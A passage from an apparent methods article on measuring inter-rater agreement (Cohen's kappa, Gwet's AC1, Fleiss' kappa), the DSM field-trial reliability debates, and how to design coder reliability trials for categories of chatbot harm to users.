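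AC1 replaces kappa's chance agreement with 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases that each coder marks, averaged across the two coders. For the rare harm, this is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98. For the common harm, AC1 is 0.96. The rare harm now scores higher than the common one, although its kappa is only 0.49.

Vach and Gerke (*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, 2023) point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*), which AC1 uses as the agreement expected by chance, is also the rate at which two coders would disagree if their answers were unrelated. They find it counterintuitive that AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. They also show that AC1 can be high even when coders agree as little as their marking rates allow. If two coders each mark 90 per cent of cases, they must agree on at least 80 per cent, and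 at that minimum AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

The problem is worse for rare harms. Suppose each coder marks 20 of the 1,000 conversations and they never mark the same one. Positive agreement is zero and kappa is −0.02, but AC1 is 0.96. Shankar and Bangdiwala found the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, more stable than kappa when categories are unbalanced, and they recommend it. It is also 0.96 here. A company could truthfully report 0.96 on either statistic for a category that its coders never agreed was present. AC1 may be useful as a supplement, but a regulator shouldn't accept it in place of kappa and positive agreement.

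### Choosing a coefficient for the design of the trial

Cohen's kappa suits two particular coders whose habits may differ, such as a human and an LLM judge. When the coders are interchangeable, such as any two members of an agency's staff, intraclass kappa is better. Intraclass kappa, which for two coders is identical to the older Scott's pi, calculates chance agreement from the average share of cases that the coders mark, instead of from each coder's own share. This reduces the reward for disagreeing about how common a harm is. For example, the coders who marked 70 and 30 of 100 cases get 0.20 instead of 0.31.

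Fleiss' kappa extends this approach to three or more coders, with the same number of ratings for every case. Agreement is the share of coder pairs that agree on each case, averaged across all cases. If two of three coders mark a conversation, one of the three pairs agrees. Suppose three coders read 1,000 conversations. All three mark 10 of them, exactly two mark another 10, exactly one marks another 10, and nobody marks the other 970. Average agreement is 98.67 per cent, chance agreement is again 96.08 per cent, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.66. Extra coders don't remove the first paradox. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability in the Case of Dichotomous and Trichotomous Indicators* (2026) found it with three observers of animal welfare.

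Krippendorff's alpha is useful when the number of coders varies between cases, including when some coders have skipped cases. It drops cases that only one person coded and adjusts the result slightly upward, which matters only in tiny samples. It can also handle ordered categories, as can weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. With two coders, no missing answers and 1,000 conversations, alpha is practically the same as intraclass kappa.

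*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2025) generalises Fleiss' kappa to cases with several labels, like the warehouse worker's. It recommends also checking kappa for each category, because the overall value can be high even when one category's is low. In the invented trial, for example, combining the two tables gives 2,000 decisions and a kappa of 0.95, even though kappa for the rare harm is 0.49.

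The choice of coefficient matters much less when a harm is neither rare nor nearly universal. In an example from Gwet's chapter, one rater put 55 of 100 subjects in a category and the other put 40 in it, and Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and AC1 were all between 0.49 and 0.52.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977).

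| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch thought their divisions were useful but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Other statisticians have changed the wording. In the textbook section *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland prefers Douglas Altman's version, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and anything up to 0.20 is "poor". The developers of DSM-5 set their own thresholds.

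None of these labels accounts for the consequences of coding errors. A kappa of 0.49 is "moderate" whether the category is used to impose fines or only for research. How often a second coder confirms the first coder's marks at that kappa also depends on the base rate. If coders mark 2 per cent of cases, the second coder will confirm 50 per cent of the first coder's marks. If they mark half of all cases, the second coder will confirm about 75 per cent.

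The labels are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. Vach and Gerke object to using them for AC1, a practice that goes back at least to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013). If the labels were applied to AC1, the two coders who never marked the same conversation would have "almost perfect" agreement.

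### How few positive cases widen the interval

Kappa is estimated from a sample, and its precision depends heavily on how many cases contain the harm. For the rare harm, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.098. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.098, or 0.30 to 0.68, which runs from "fair" to "substantial". For the common harm, with the same number of conversations, the interval is 0.94 to 0.98.

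The rare-harm interval is about 11 times as wide because nearly all the information comes from the 30 conversations that at least one coder marked. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side would take about 14,800 conversations with the same proportions. With 200 conversations, the formula gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.92, and it is unreliable with so few marks.

In published trials of chatbot taxonomies, kappa for a rare category can easily depend on a single coding decision. Zhang and colleagues reported a kappa above 0.67 in every harm category, based on 400 excerpts. If those excerpts had roughly the same mix of harms as their full set, only four or five contained a privacy violation. Suppose both coders marked the same four excerpts as privacy violations, and each marked one more that the other did not. Kappa would be 0.80. If one coder had not marked one of the four shared excerpts, kappa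 would be 0.66.

If a trial has more than two coders, its report should name the method used to calculate its confidence intervals. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula researchers commonly use for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, although SPSS and other software packages have implemented it.

For each category, the developers should publish the full table of counts, along with kappa, positive and negative agreement, and their confidence intervals. With three or more coders, they should replace the table with the number of cases that none, one, two or more of them marked, plus each coder's own total. An overall kappa can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them. Readers need the counts to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, and can't recover them from kappa alone.

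## What the DSM field trials tested and why their results were disputed

Kappas for the same disorder vary widely from one trial to another. For schizophrenia, the DSM-III trials of the late 1970s produced a kappa of 0.81, and the DSM-5 trials three decades later produced 0.46. The definition of schizophrenia changed in between, but so did how researchers chose patients and how the second clinician learned about them. Anyone borrowing psychiatry's thresholds for a taxonomy of chatbot harms needs to know which kind of trial they came from.

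### Disagreement under DSM-I and DSM-II

The first two editions of the DSM, from 1952 and 1968, described each disorder so briefly that clinicians had to rely largely on their own idea of it. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) reviews the studies of that period. In one, pairs of psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 patients in state hospitals and agreed on the specific subtype about half the time. In another, ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases, and a second opinion had a 57 per cent chance of matching the first. Psychiatrists who examined 90 outpatients about three days apart agreed slightly more often, at 63 per cent.

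In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients. The pairs agreed on 54 per cent of specific diagnoses overall, but on 81 per cent when both psychiatrists felt certain. Researchers could therefore make almost any manual look more reliable by excluding patients whose diagnosis a psychiatrist was unsure of, although a second opinion matters most for these patients.

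Aboraya and colleagues also describe a study in which two psychiatrists interviewed the same patient, then met to work out why they disagreed. The psychiatrists attributed 62.5 per cent of disagreements to the diagnostic system, 32.5 per cent to inconsistency by the clinician and 5 per cent to the patient. These percentages are not very trustworthy, because psychiatrists may find it easier to blame the diagnostic system than their own interviews, but the figures gave reformers a reason to start with the definitions.

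Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, recalculated the results of six studies published between 1956 and 1972 as kappas. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, list some of the values: 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders, which include depression and mania. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. They argued that a classification must be reliable to be valid, though reliability doesn't guarantee validity. If psychiatrists couldn't agree on who had schizophrenia, research on its causes or treatment had a weak basis.

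### Explicit criteria and the DSM-III trials

Robert Spitzer then led the work on DSM-III, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 1980. It replaced the short descriptions with explicit criteria. To diagnose depression, a clinician checks whether a patient has had a depressed mood or loss of pleasure for two weeks, together with a required number of other symptoms such as insomnia or poor concentration, rather than judging whether she resembles a typical case.

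Researchers already had some evidence that criteria alone might not be enough. Boberg and colleagues include a 1977 study in which Helzer and colleagues used explicit criteria and got kappas of 0.82 for mania and 0.76 for anxiety, but 0.58 for schizophrenia. That was about the same as the schizophrenia value Spitzer and Fleiss had calculated for the older studies.

For the DSM-III trials, Spitzer's team recruited practising clinicians in general clinical settings, who interviewed patients in their usual way. For about two-thirds of the patients, two clinicians conducted separate interviews on different occasions. For the rest, one clinician conducted a single interview and both rated it. Sharing an interview removes a common source of disagreement, because both clinicians hear the same answers.

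Accounts of how patients entered the DSM-III trials conflict. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the sample as random. But Kraemer and colleagues wrote in a 2012 letter that clinicians could choose which patients to evaluate, and that the organisers trusted them to work independently and report every result. If the letter is right, clinicians could have avoided confusing patients without meaning to cheat, and Beck's figures suggest how much that might have improved the results.

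Boberg and colleagues take high kappas from the 1980 manual: 0.81 for schizophrenia, 0.83 for affective disorders and 0.72 for anxiety disorders. Many of them measure agreement on a class of disorders rather than a specific diagnosis. If one clinician diagnosed panic disorder and the other generalised anxiety disorder, they still counted as agreeing on anxiety disorder. Spitzer's team applied its 0.7 standard for good agreement to these classes. A developer of a chatbot taxonomy could raise its figures in the same way, by reporting agreement on "psychological harm" when a regulator needs to distinguish dependence from delusions.

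The samples were also small. In the 1979 trial report, many diagnoses had fewer than six patients. According to Kraemer and colleagues, four kappas were a perfect 1.00, each based on three or fewer cases, and two were below zero, each based on one case or none. They found only three diagnostic groups with at least 25 cases. The kappas were 0.54 for any personality disorder, 0.59 for all affective disorders and 0.65 for major affective disorders, all below Spitzer's own standard of 0.7. The 1979 report gave no confidence intervals.

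Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, objected to how DSM-III's supporters had presented such results. They argued that no multi-site study had shown ordinary clinicians using any edition of the manual reliably in routine work, although the profession widely believed that DSM-III had solved the reliability problem. They saw the scientific language around the manual partly as a bid for professional legitimacy. Their book on the making of DSM-III also argued that a small group of researchers had interpreted the reliability findings to promote its own view of mental illness over the Freudian one.

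Spitzer's group could have wanted to defeat the Freudians and still have written better criteria, so the argument about motives doesn't bear on whether the definitions worked. The objection about evidence is harder to answer, given the sample sizes. According to *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, an article on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, Kirk and Kutchins also thought that kappa had shut most people out of the debate. Few people can say whether a kappa of 0.6 is acceptable, although anyone can have an opinion on whether a patient diagnosed with schizophrenia should have only an even chance of getting the same diagnosis from a second doctor.

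The DSM-IV trials, in the early 1990s, focused less on reliability and mainly measured how many patients would gain or lose a diagnosis if the criteria changed. They recruited selected patients in specialist settings and used structured research interviews, in which the interviewer follows a script. In the reliability tests, two clinicians often watched the same videotape. High agreement under these conditions indicates that trained people can apply the criteria consistently to the same answers, but not that a patient would get the same diagnosis at two clinics.

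### How the DSM-5 trials worked

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes a design that came much closer to addressing the two-clinics question. The American Psychiatric Association chose 11 academic centres from 49 applicants, ten in the United States and one in Toronto. Seven treated adults and four treated children. A central team designed and analysed the trials so that the experts who had proposed the new criteria would not evaluate their own work. The 279 clinicians came from several mental health professions and received only the kind of training that any clinician could get after the manual was published.

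Rare disorders posed the same problem as rare chatbot harms. If 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disorder, researchers need about 560 randomly chosen patients to find 28 who have it, roughly the number that brings kappa's standard error below 0.1. No site could recruit that many for each diagnosis. Instead, staff screened consecutive patients and sorted them into groups, or strata, by their existing DSM-IV diagnosis or, for new disorders, by symptoms that made the diagnosis likely. Patients who fit several strata went into the rarest one. The team aimed for about 50 patients per stratum and weighted the results to match the clinic's actual mix of patients.

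Two randomly chosen clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. The interval had to be long enough for independent judgements but short enough that few patients would recover or develop something new. Neither clinician had screened the patient or knew the patient's previous diagnosis. Each conducted their usual interview and then completed a computerised checklist of the diagnostic criteria. The sites enrolled 2,246 patients, and more than 86 per cent attended both interviews. Unlike many earlier studies, the trials did not exclude patients with several disorders or an unclear condition.

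### The argument over what counts as good enough

The last interviews took place in October 2011. In January 2012, before any results were public, Kraemer and four colleagues from the DSM-5 project published their expectations. A kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, 0.6 to 0.8 would be cause for celebration, 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable.

They argued that earlier researchers had exaggerated reliability by removing sources of disagreement from their trials. If the same clinician reviews the same recording twice, the clinician and the patient's answers are the same both times. If two clinicians review one recording, they may interpret it differently, but the patient's answers stay the same. Only separate interviews include both the differences between clinicians and the changes in what a patient tells them. Kappa should therefore fall from each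 of these designs to the next, even if the diagnostic criteria stay the same.

Kraemer and colleagues also compared psychiatry with the rest of medicine, where few researchers had run such demanding tests. When doctors separately judged anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid, kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. They ranged from 0.39 to 0.43 for skin and soft-tissue infections, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examination findings. Psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more than doctors who can look at a rash.

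A diagnosis with a low kappa can also be useful when the disorder is rare. With a prevalence of 5 per cent and a kappa of 0.2, a patient with a positive first diagnosis has a 24 per cent chance of a positive second one, compared with 4 per cent for everyone else. That difference helps a doctor decide whom to examine again, but an insurer or court would be wrong to treat a positive first diagnosis as settled, since about three in four second opinions would contradict it.

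Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, replied in May that the proposal would take psychiatry backwards. Psychiatric researchers had generally followed Fleiss, who considered kappas below 0.4 poor. The three medical comparisons showed the agreement some doctors had achieved, but that did not mean medicine considered it acceptable, and the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own result poor. Spitzer and his co-authors also cited the part of the DSM-III trials that used separate interviews, where the overall kappa was 0.66 for axis I disorders, which excluded personality disorders. They concluded that ordinary clinicians could reach at least 0.6, so anything lower should cause concern.

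Kraemer and colleagues replied to the letter by criticizing DSM-III as a precedent. The clinicians in its trials had chosen their own patients, and nobody had enforced independent diagnoses. Both weaknesses tend to inflate kappa. They added that an overall kappa made little sense when the values for individual disorders differed so much. They argued that standards should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that doctors find useful, not what psychiatrists hope to achieve.

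Kraemer and colleagues were right that the DSM-III figure is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark. But Spitzer, Williams and Endicott were also right that three examples of poor agreement in medicine don't make poor agreement acceptable. A kappa of 0.2 is low for a diagnosis that leads to years of medication, whatever the kappa for pelvic examinations. Neither side derived a threshold from the harm that a wrong diagnosis causes in a particular use.

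Critics also disagreed about what the old standard had been. Psychiatric Times' *Two Fallacies Invalidate DSM-5 Field Trials* accused the DSM-5 team of preparing readers for bad news, and described kappas above 0.8 as historically good and those under 0.6 as poor. Spitzer's team had called values above 0.7 good. When Regier and colleagues published the results, they labeled 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", and 0.2 to 0.4 "questionable", although the January commentary had called that lowest range acceptable.

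### What the DSM-5 trials found

Regier and colleagues reported 23 kappas that they considered precise enough to interpret. The table gives the pooled value where more than one site tested a diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% interval | Values at individual sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.66, 0.72 |
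| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (children) | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.71 | 0.45, 0.71 |
| Complex somatic symptom disorder | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.77 | One site |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Binge eating disorder | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.77 | One site |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.34, 0.75 |
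| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.65 | One site |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.18, 0.76 |
| Avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder (children) | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.68 | One site |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | One site |
| Oppositional defiant disorder (children) | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.61 | One site |
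| Mild traumatic brain injury | 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.55 | One site |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Major depressive disorder (children) | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.23, 0.33 |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (children) | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.36 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.49 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 0.21 | −0.02 to 0.47 | One site |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | One site |
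| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (children) | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.17 | 0.02, 0.13 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | −0.04, 0.19 |
| Nonsuicidal self-injury (children) | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 | One site |

The Houston site tested both PTSD and major depression, so the reliability of the two diagnoses can be compared within one clinic. About 42 per cent of its patients had PTSD, and kappa was 0.69, which implies that a second clinician would confirm a PTSD diagnosis about 82 per cent of the time. About 36 per cent had major depression, and kappa was 0.25, so a second clinician would confirm that diagnosis only about 52 per cent of the time. The second clinician would also diagnose depression in 27 per cent of the patients whom the first had not diagnosed with it.

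Pooling hid some large differences between sites. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic but 0.18 at UCLA, and the pooled value of 0.48 describes neither site. Regier and colleagues advised caution in such cases. They suggested that clinicians diagnosed disruptive mood dysregulation disorder more consistently at the Colorado site because most patients there were inpatients, who were more severely ill and whom staff could observe for longer. By contrast, clinicians agreed well on PTSD at both sites that tested it, but both included veterans' hospitals, so the trials don't show whether clinicians would agree as well in a general practice.

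The results also varied in precision. The researchers had aimed for a standard error below 0.1, which gives a confidence interval about 0.4 wide, but they reported results with intervals up to 0.5 wide. The interval for antisocial personality disorder runs from slightly worse than chance to the middle of the "good" range, so calling its kappa "questionable" overstates what the trial showed. For eight other diagnoses, no site recruited enough patients to reach even this precision.

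In *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the same journal issue, Freedman and colleagues (2013) called the findings mixed. They considered PTSD a historic success and depression obviously a problem, partly because its criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. They estimated that about two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would receive a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. The estimate is rough because it counts borderline personality disorder as reliable, despite a kappa of only 0.34 at Houston, and fills the "other diagnosis" group of an adult clinic with childhood attention deficit disorder.

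Their point about time is more persuasive. In the trials, each clinician had one interview and little information from anyone else, whereas a treating doctor can see how an illness develops over months. A low kappa from single interviews may be a reason to require a second interview before acting on the diagnosis, rather than to abandon it.

### Why depression scored so low

The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low agreement on that diagnosis. Regier and colleagues also checked generalised anxiety disorder under both the old and the proposed criteria and found little difference. Either the disorders had always been this hard to diagnose consistently, or something about the trial had lowered agreement.

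In Psychiatric News (2012), David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, offered two explanations for the disagreement. The trials had paid much attention to new diagnoses that often accompany depression and anxiety, and the symptoms of both can fluctuate over several weeks. Fluctuation seems unlikely to explain much of it. Freedman and colleagues noted that when adult patients rated their own depressive symptoms twice during the trials, the two ratings agreed well, with coefficients above 0.6, so patients apparently described themselves more consistently than their clinicians did.

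Regier and colleagues put more emphasis on disagreements about patients with several disorders. Suppose a veteran meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. One clinician has time for a thorough assessment and records all four. Another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms and records only that. They agree on PTSD but not on the other three. Houston's figures for PTSD, depression and alcohol use disorder follow this pattern. DSM-III had largely prevented such disagreements with trumping rules like the one for eating disorders, but later editions removed some of these rules because they deprived clinicians of valuable information.

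This could easily happen with the warehouse worker whose chatbot confirmed his delusions. One coder might record delusions, sleep loss and isolation, while another records only the delusions and treats the other two as part of the same episode. Kappa for isolation would then be low even if both coders understood its definition. The developers would need to add a rule about when to count a harm separately, rather than rewrite the definition of isolation.

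### Separate interviews, recordings and written cases

The DSM-5 results did not show how much of the fall in kappa came from the trial design. Chmielewski and colleagues tested this in *Method Matters* (2015). They diagnosed 339 psychiatric patients with a structured interview for DSM-IV. A second clinician made diagnoses from an audio recording for 49 of them and conducted a new interview for 218. The average kappa was 0.80 with recordings and 0.47 with separate interviews, although both methods used the same manual and type of interview.

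A listener can hear only the answers to questions the first clinician asked. If that clinician decides early on that a patient isn't depressed and skips the remaining questions about depression, the listener has little evidence for a different conclusion. A clinician who conducts a new interview may ask those questions and get a different result. Chmielewski and colleagues also found that patients' reports of their symptoms stayed stable between interviews and that changes in those reports did not predict changes in diagnosis, which is further evidence against Kupfer's explanation. The sample of recordings was small, but the gap is so wide that a comparison between the DSM-IV and DSM-5 trials is very weak evidence of which manual had better criteria.

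In a major World Health Organization trial of ICD-11, its own international classification, two clinicians attended the same interview and then diagnosed the patient separately. Reed and colleagues reported in 2018 on 339 clinicians who assessed 1,806 patients at 28 centres in 13 countries, working in local languages. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. These are much higher than many of the DSM-5 figures, but agreement was easier to reach because the ICD-11 trial tested only whether two clinicians with the same information apply the guidelines alike. That design is sensible for an organisation that wants to find badly worded guidelines, because differences in interviewing would make the effects of wording harder to see.

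WHO also ran internet studies in which clinicians were randomly assigned the old or new guidelines and used them to diagnose written cases. Researchers could change one feature of a case at a time and see which part of a guideline caused disagreement. The studies couldn't show whether clinicians would notice the same feature in a live interview.

Doctors can disagree even when they read identical written information. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose two of nine cases each, using a list of 30 diagnoses from ICD-10, the previous edition. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors with the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 per cent of the time. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than trainees, and years of experience made no significant difference.

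Disagreement was concentrated in certain cases. In one case, 94 per cent of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. In another, written to depict schizophrenia, 41 per cent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37 per cent chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones. They suggest that the overall figure of 0.48 may be an upper bound for ordinary practice, since every doctor had the same information. That is doubtful, because four of the nine cases concerned schizophrenia or a related disorder, which the doctors found hardest, and a typical clinic could have an easier mix. The doctors were also not explicitly told to work through the ICD-10 criteria. The pattern of errors is more useful than the overall figure because it shows which distinction the guidelines or the training need to address.

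### Applying these lessons to a new classification

A regulator should choose the trial design according to how it will use the categories. If its staff will code complete chat logs, two coders can read the same logs, because staff would have only the log in practice. If staff will instead interview injured users or their families, having two coders read the same interviewer's notes would overstate reliability, much as recordings did in Chmielewski and colleagues' study, so the trial would need two separate interviews for each case.

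The coders should be the people who will do the job later, with the training they will get for it. The DSM-5 team came close to this, but it ran its trials at academic centres with patients who could speak and read English. Freedman and colleagues warned that results might differ elsewhere. A taxonomy tested only by its developers, or by researchers who discussed the definitions for months, could fail when a busy complaints officer uses it.

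Developers need to publish their thresholds before they collect data, and state what will happen to a category that misses them. Kraemer and colleagues published theirs before the results but after the last interview, which left room for suspicion. Clarke and colleagues said the trials would inform decisions about the manual but not determine them. The American Psychiatric Association left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder and placed nonsuicidal self-injury among the conditions for further study. It accepted disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, although the kappas were near zero at two of three sites. Expert judgement may have justified this, but the kappas couldn't settle the matter because nobody had decided beforehand what would happen to a category with a "questionable" result.

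Publishing every result matters as much as setting the threshold. Nonsuicidal self-injury had a kappa of 0.77 at the Columbia site, but the site had too few cases, so the confidence interval ran from 0.25 to 0.99. At Baystate, where the sample was adequate, kappa was −0.03. A developer who published only the Columbia figure could have rated the category's reliability "very good". Regier and colleagues reported both figures, along with the other imprecise results, so their critics could use them against them.

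Even a taxonomy that passes reliability tests may classify the wrong thing. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably although it doesn't identify a single disease. Shared expectations can also lead coders to agree on a wrong answer. Two coders who have read news stories about AI psychosis may agree that a chatbot caused a man's delusions, when his medical records would show that the delusions began a year before he installed it.

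## Running a coder reliability trial on AI harm categories

A reliability trial tests whether people can apply a codebook consistently without its developers present. The developers choose coders, draw cases, train the coders and have them work alone. They calculate agreement before anyone discusses the cases, revise the codebook, and repeat the test with new cases and new coders. Researchers who study chatbot harms have mostly followed this order but stopped before repeating the test.

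### Choosing coders

If companies will sort users' complaints for an annual report, the coders in the trial need to be complaints staff from several companies. Clinicians are suitable coders if the law requires clinical judgement, but agreement among them is weak evidence that a complaints officer could do the same work.

Many research teams have coded the cases themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which has 14 codes for signs of emotional overreliance and 35 for harms. Five of its authors coded 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Moore and colleagues shared the coding of their validation sample among seven authors. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two team members classified public reports of AI incidents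 involving children. Authors know what they meant by a definition, so they can agree on cases that its wording leaves unclear.

Clinicians did the coding in two other studies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues) tested VERA-MH, a set of criteria for judging how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which ran the study. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used three psychiatrists, deliberately chosen for their different specialisms and theoretical outlooks. By contrast, the two raters in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. They judged chatbots' replies to messages from people with psychosis.

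| Study | Coders | What they coded | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five authors, three to five per conversation | 114 donated conversations | Median alpha 0.76 |
| Moore and colleagues | Seven authors, three per message | 560 messages | Fleiss' kappa 0.61 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two team members | 150 incident reports | Alpha 0.73 for harm categories |
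| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 simulated conversations | Alpha 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | Two raters without clinical training | 64 chatbot replies | Kappa 0.80 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 chatbot replies | Alpha 0.15 |

The tasks in the table differ too much for it to serve as a ranking. For example, deciding whether a chatbot told a user to seek professional help is easier than rating its empathy from one to five. Only Nguyen's and Jiao's teams classified harms, and the other four studies mainly concern what chatbots or users write.

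Coders from one organisation may agree because they share habits that aren't in the codebook. A trial can reveal this if it includes coders from several organisations. Suppose pairs from the same company reach an average kappa of 0.80, while pairs from different companies reach 0.50. The codebook then leaves open questions that each company has answered in its own way. A trial with only two coders doesn't allow this comparison, and its kappa describes only that pair. Bentley and colleagues rotated their six clinicians across the conversations, so their result depended less on any one pair.

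### Drawing the cases

Cases should come from the material that coders will later work on, including the tedious and confusing parts. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's feelings are poor evidence of the user's. That makes sense in a study of reliance, but an inspector has to recognise role-play before setting it aside, and the trial's agreement figures don't cover that judgement. Reese and colleagues adapted all 16 of their test messages from published descriptions of patients with psychosis. None represented a user without psychosis, so the trial can't show how the criteria work when, for example, a novelist asks for help with a story about a prophet.

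If a harm occurs in one conversation in 500, coders have to read about 25,000 random conversations to find 50 examples. Agreement scores from small samples are hard to interpret. For example, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media posts, reports that annotators agreed on which AI capability had caused the harm in 18 of 22 items. Kappa was 0.40 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.74, and both figures depend on four disagreements.

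A large set of cases can also come from too few people. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 1,243 user messages, but about 61 per cent of them came from five transcripts. If those five users express themselves unusually clearly, coders will agree more often than they would on a thousand messages from a thousand people. Developers can limit how many messages each user contributes. They should also calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations, as Bentley and colleagues did, because messages from the same person are not independent tests of the codebook.

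Developers usually handle rare harms with enriched sampling, which includes more likely cases than a random sample would. For each of 28 codes, Moore and colleagues drew ten messages that their model had flagged and ten random messages. This gives coders enough examples for disagreements to show up, but the resulting kappa applies to the enriched sample, not to ordinary traffic.

A hypothetical trial shows how large the difference can be. A company has 100,000 conversations, and its software flags 1,000 of them as possible delusion reinforcement. Two coders read 200 of the flagged conversations and 200 of the unflagged ones.

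| | Flagged sample | Unflagged sample | Estimate for all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 120 | 0 | 600 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 20 | 2 | 1,090 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 20 | 2 | 1,090 |
| Neither marks it | 40 | 196 | 97,220 |

Kappa is 0.76 in the 400 conversations the coders read. To estimate agreement on ordinary traffic, the company has to weight each conversation by the number it represents, which is 5 for a flagged conversation and 495 for an unflagged one. With these weights, kappa falls to 0.34 and positive agreement falls from 85 to 36 per cent, because the coders' occasional stray marks lower agreement far more when nearly every conversation is harmless.

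The weighted figure is also fragile. It would have been 0.86 instead of 0.34 if the coders had not made four stray marks in the unflagged sample. The company needs to read many more unflagged conversations, or add an intermediate group that its software rated slightly suspicious. The DSM-5 trials used a similar weighting by stratum. A developer can't calculate the weighted figure afterwards without a record of how likely each case was to enter the sample.

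Developers should report both kappas and label each one. The enriched kappa indicates whether coders can separate the harm from cases that resemble it, which suits an inspector who will see only flagged conversations. The weighted kappa applies if coders will search ordinary traffic or if a company will publish a total.

### Training the coders

If a regulator plans to send companies a 20-page codebook and a one-hour video, coders in the trial should get only those. Jafari and colleagues gave their psychiatrists a 90-minute session in which they reviewed the scales, rated practice cases and discussed their differences. Nguyen and colleagues tested their codebook on five transcripts in two rounds and clarified the guidelines after each round.

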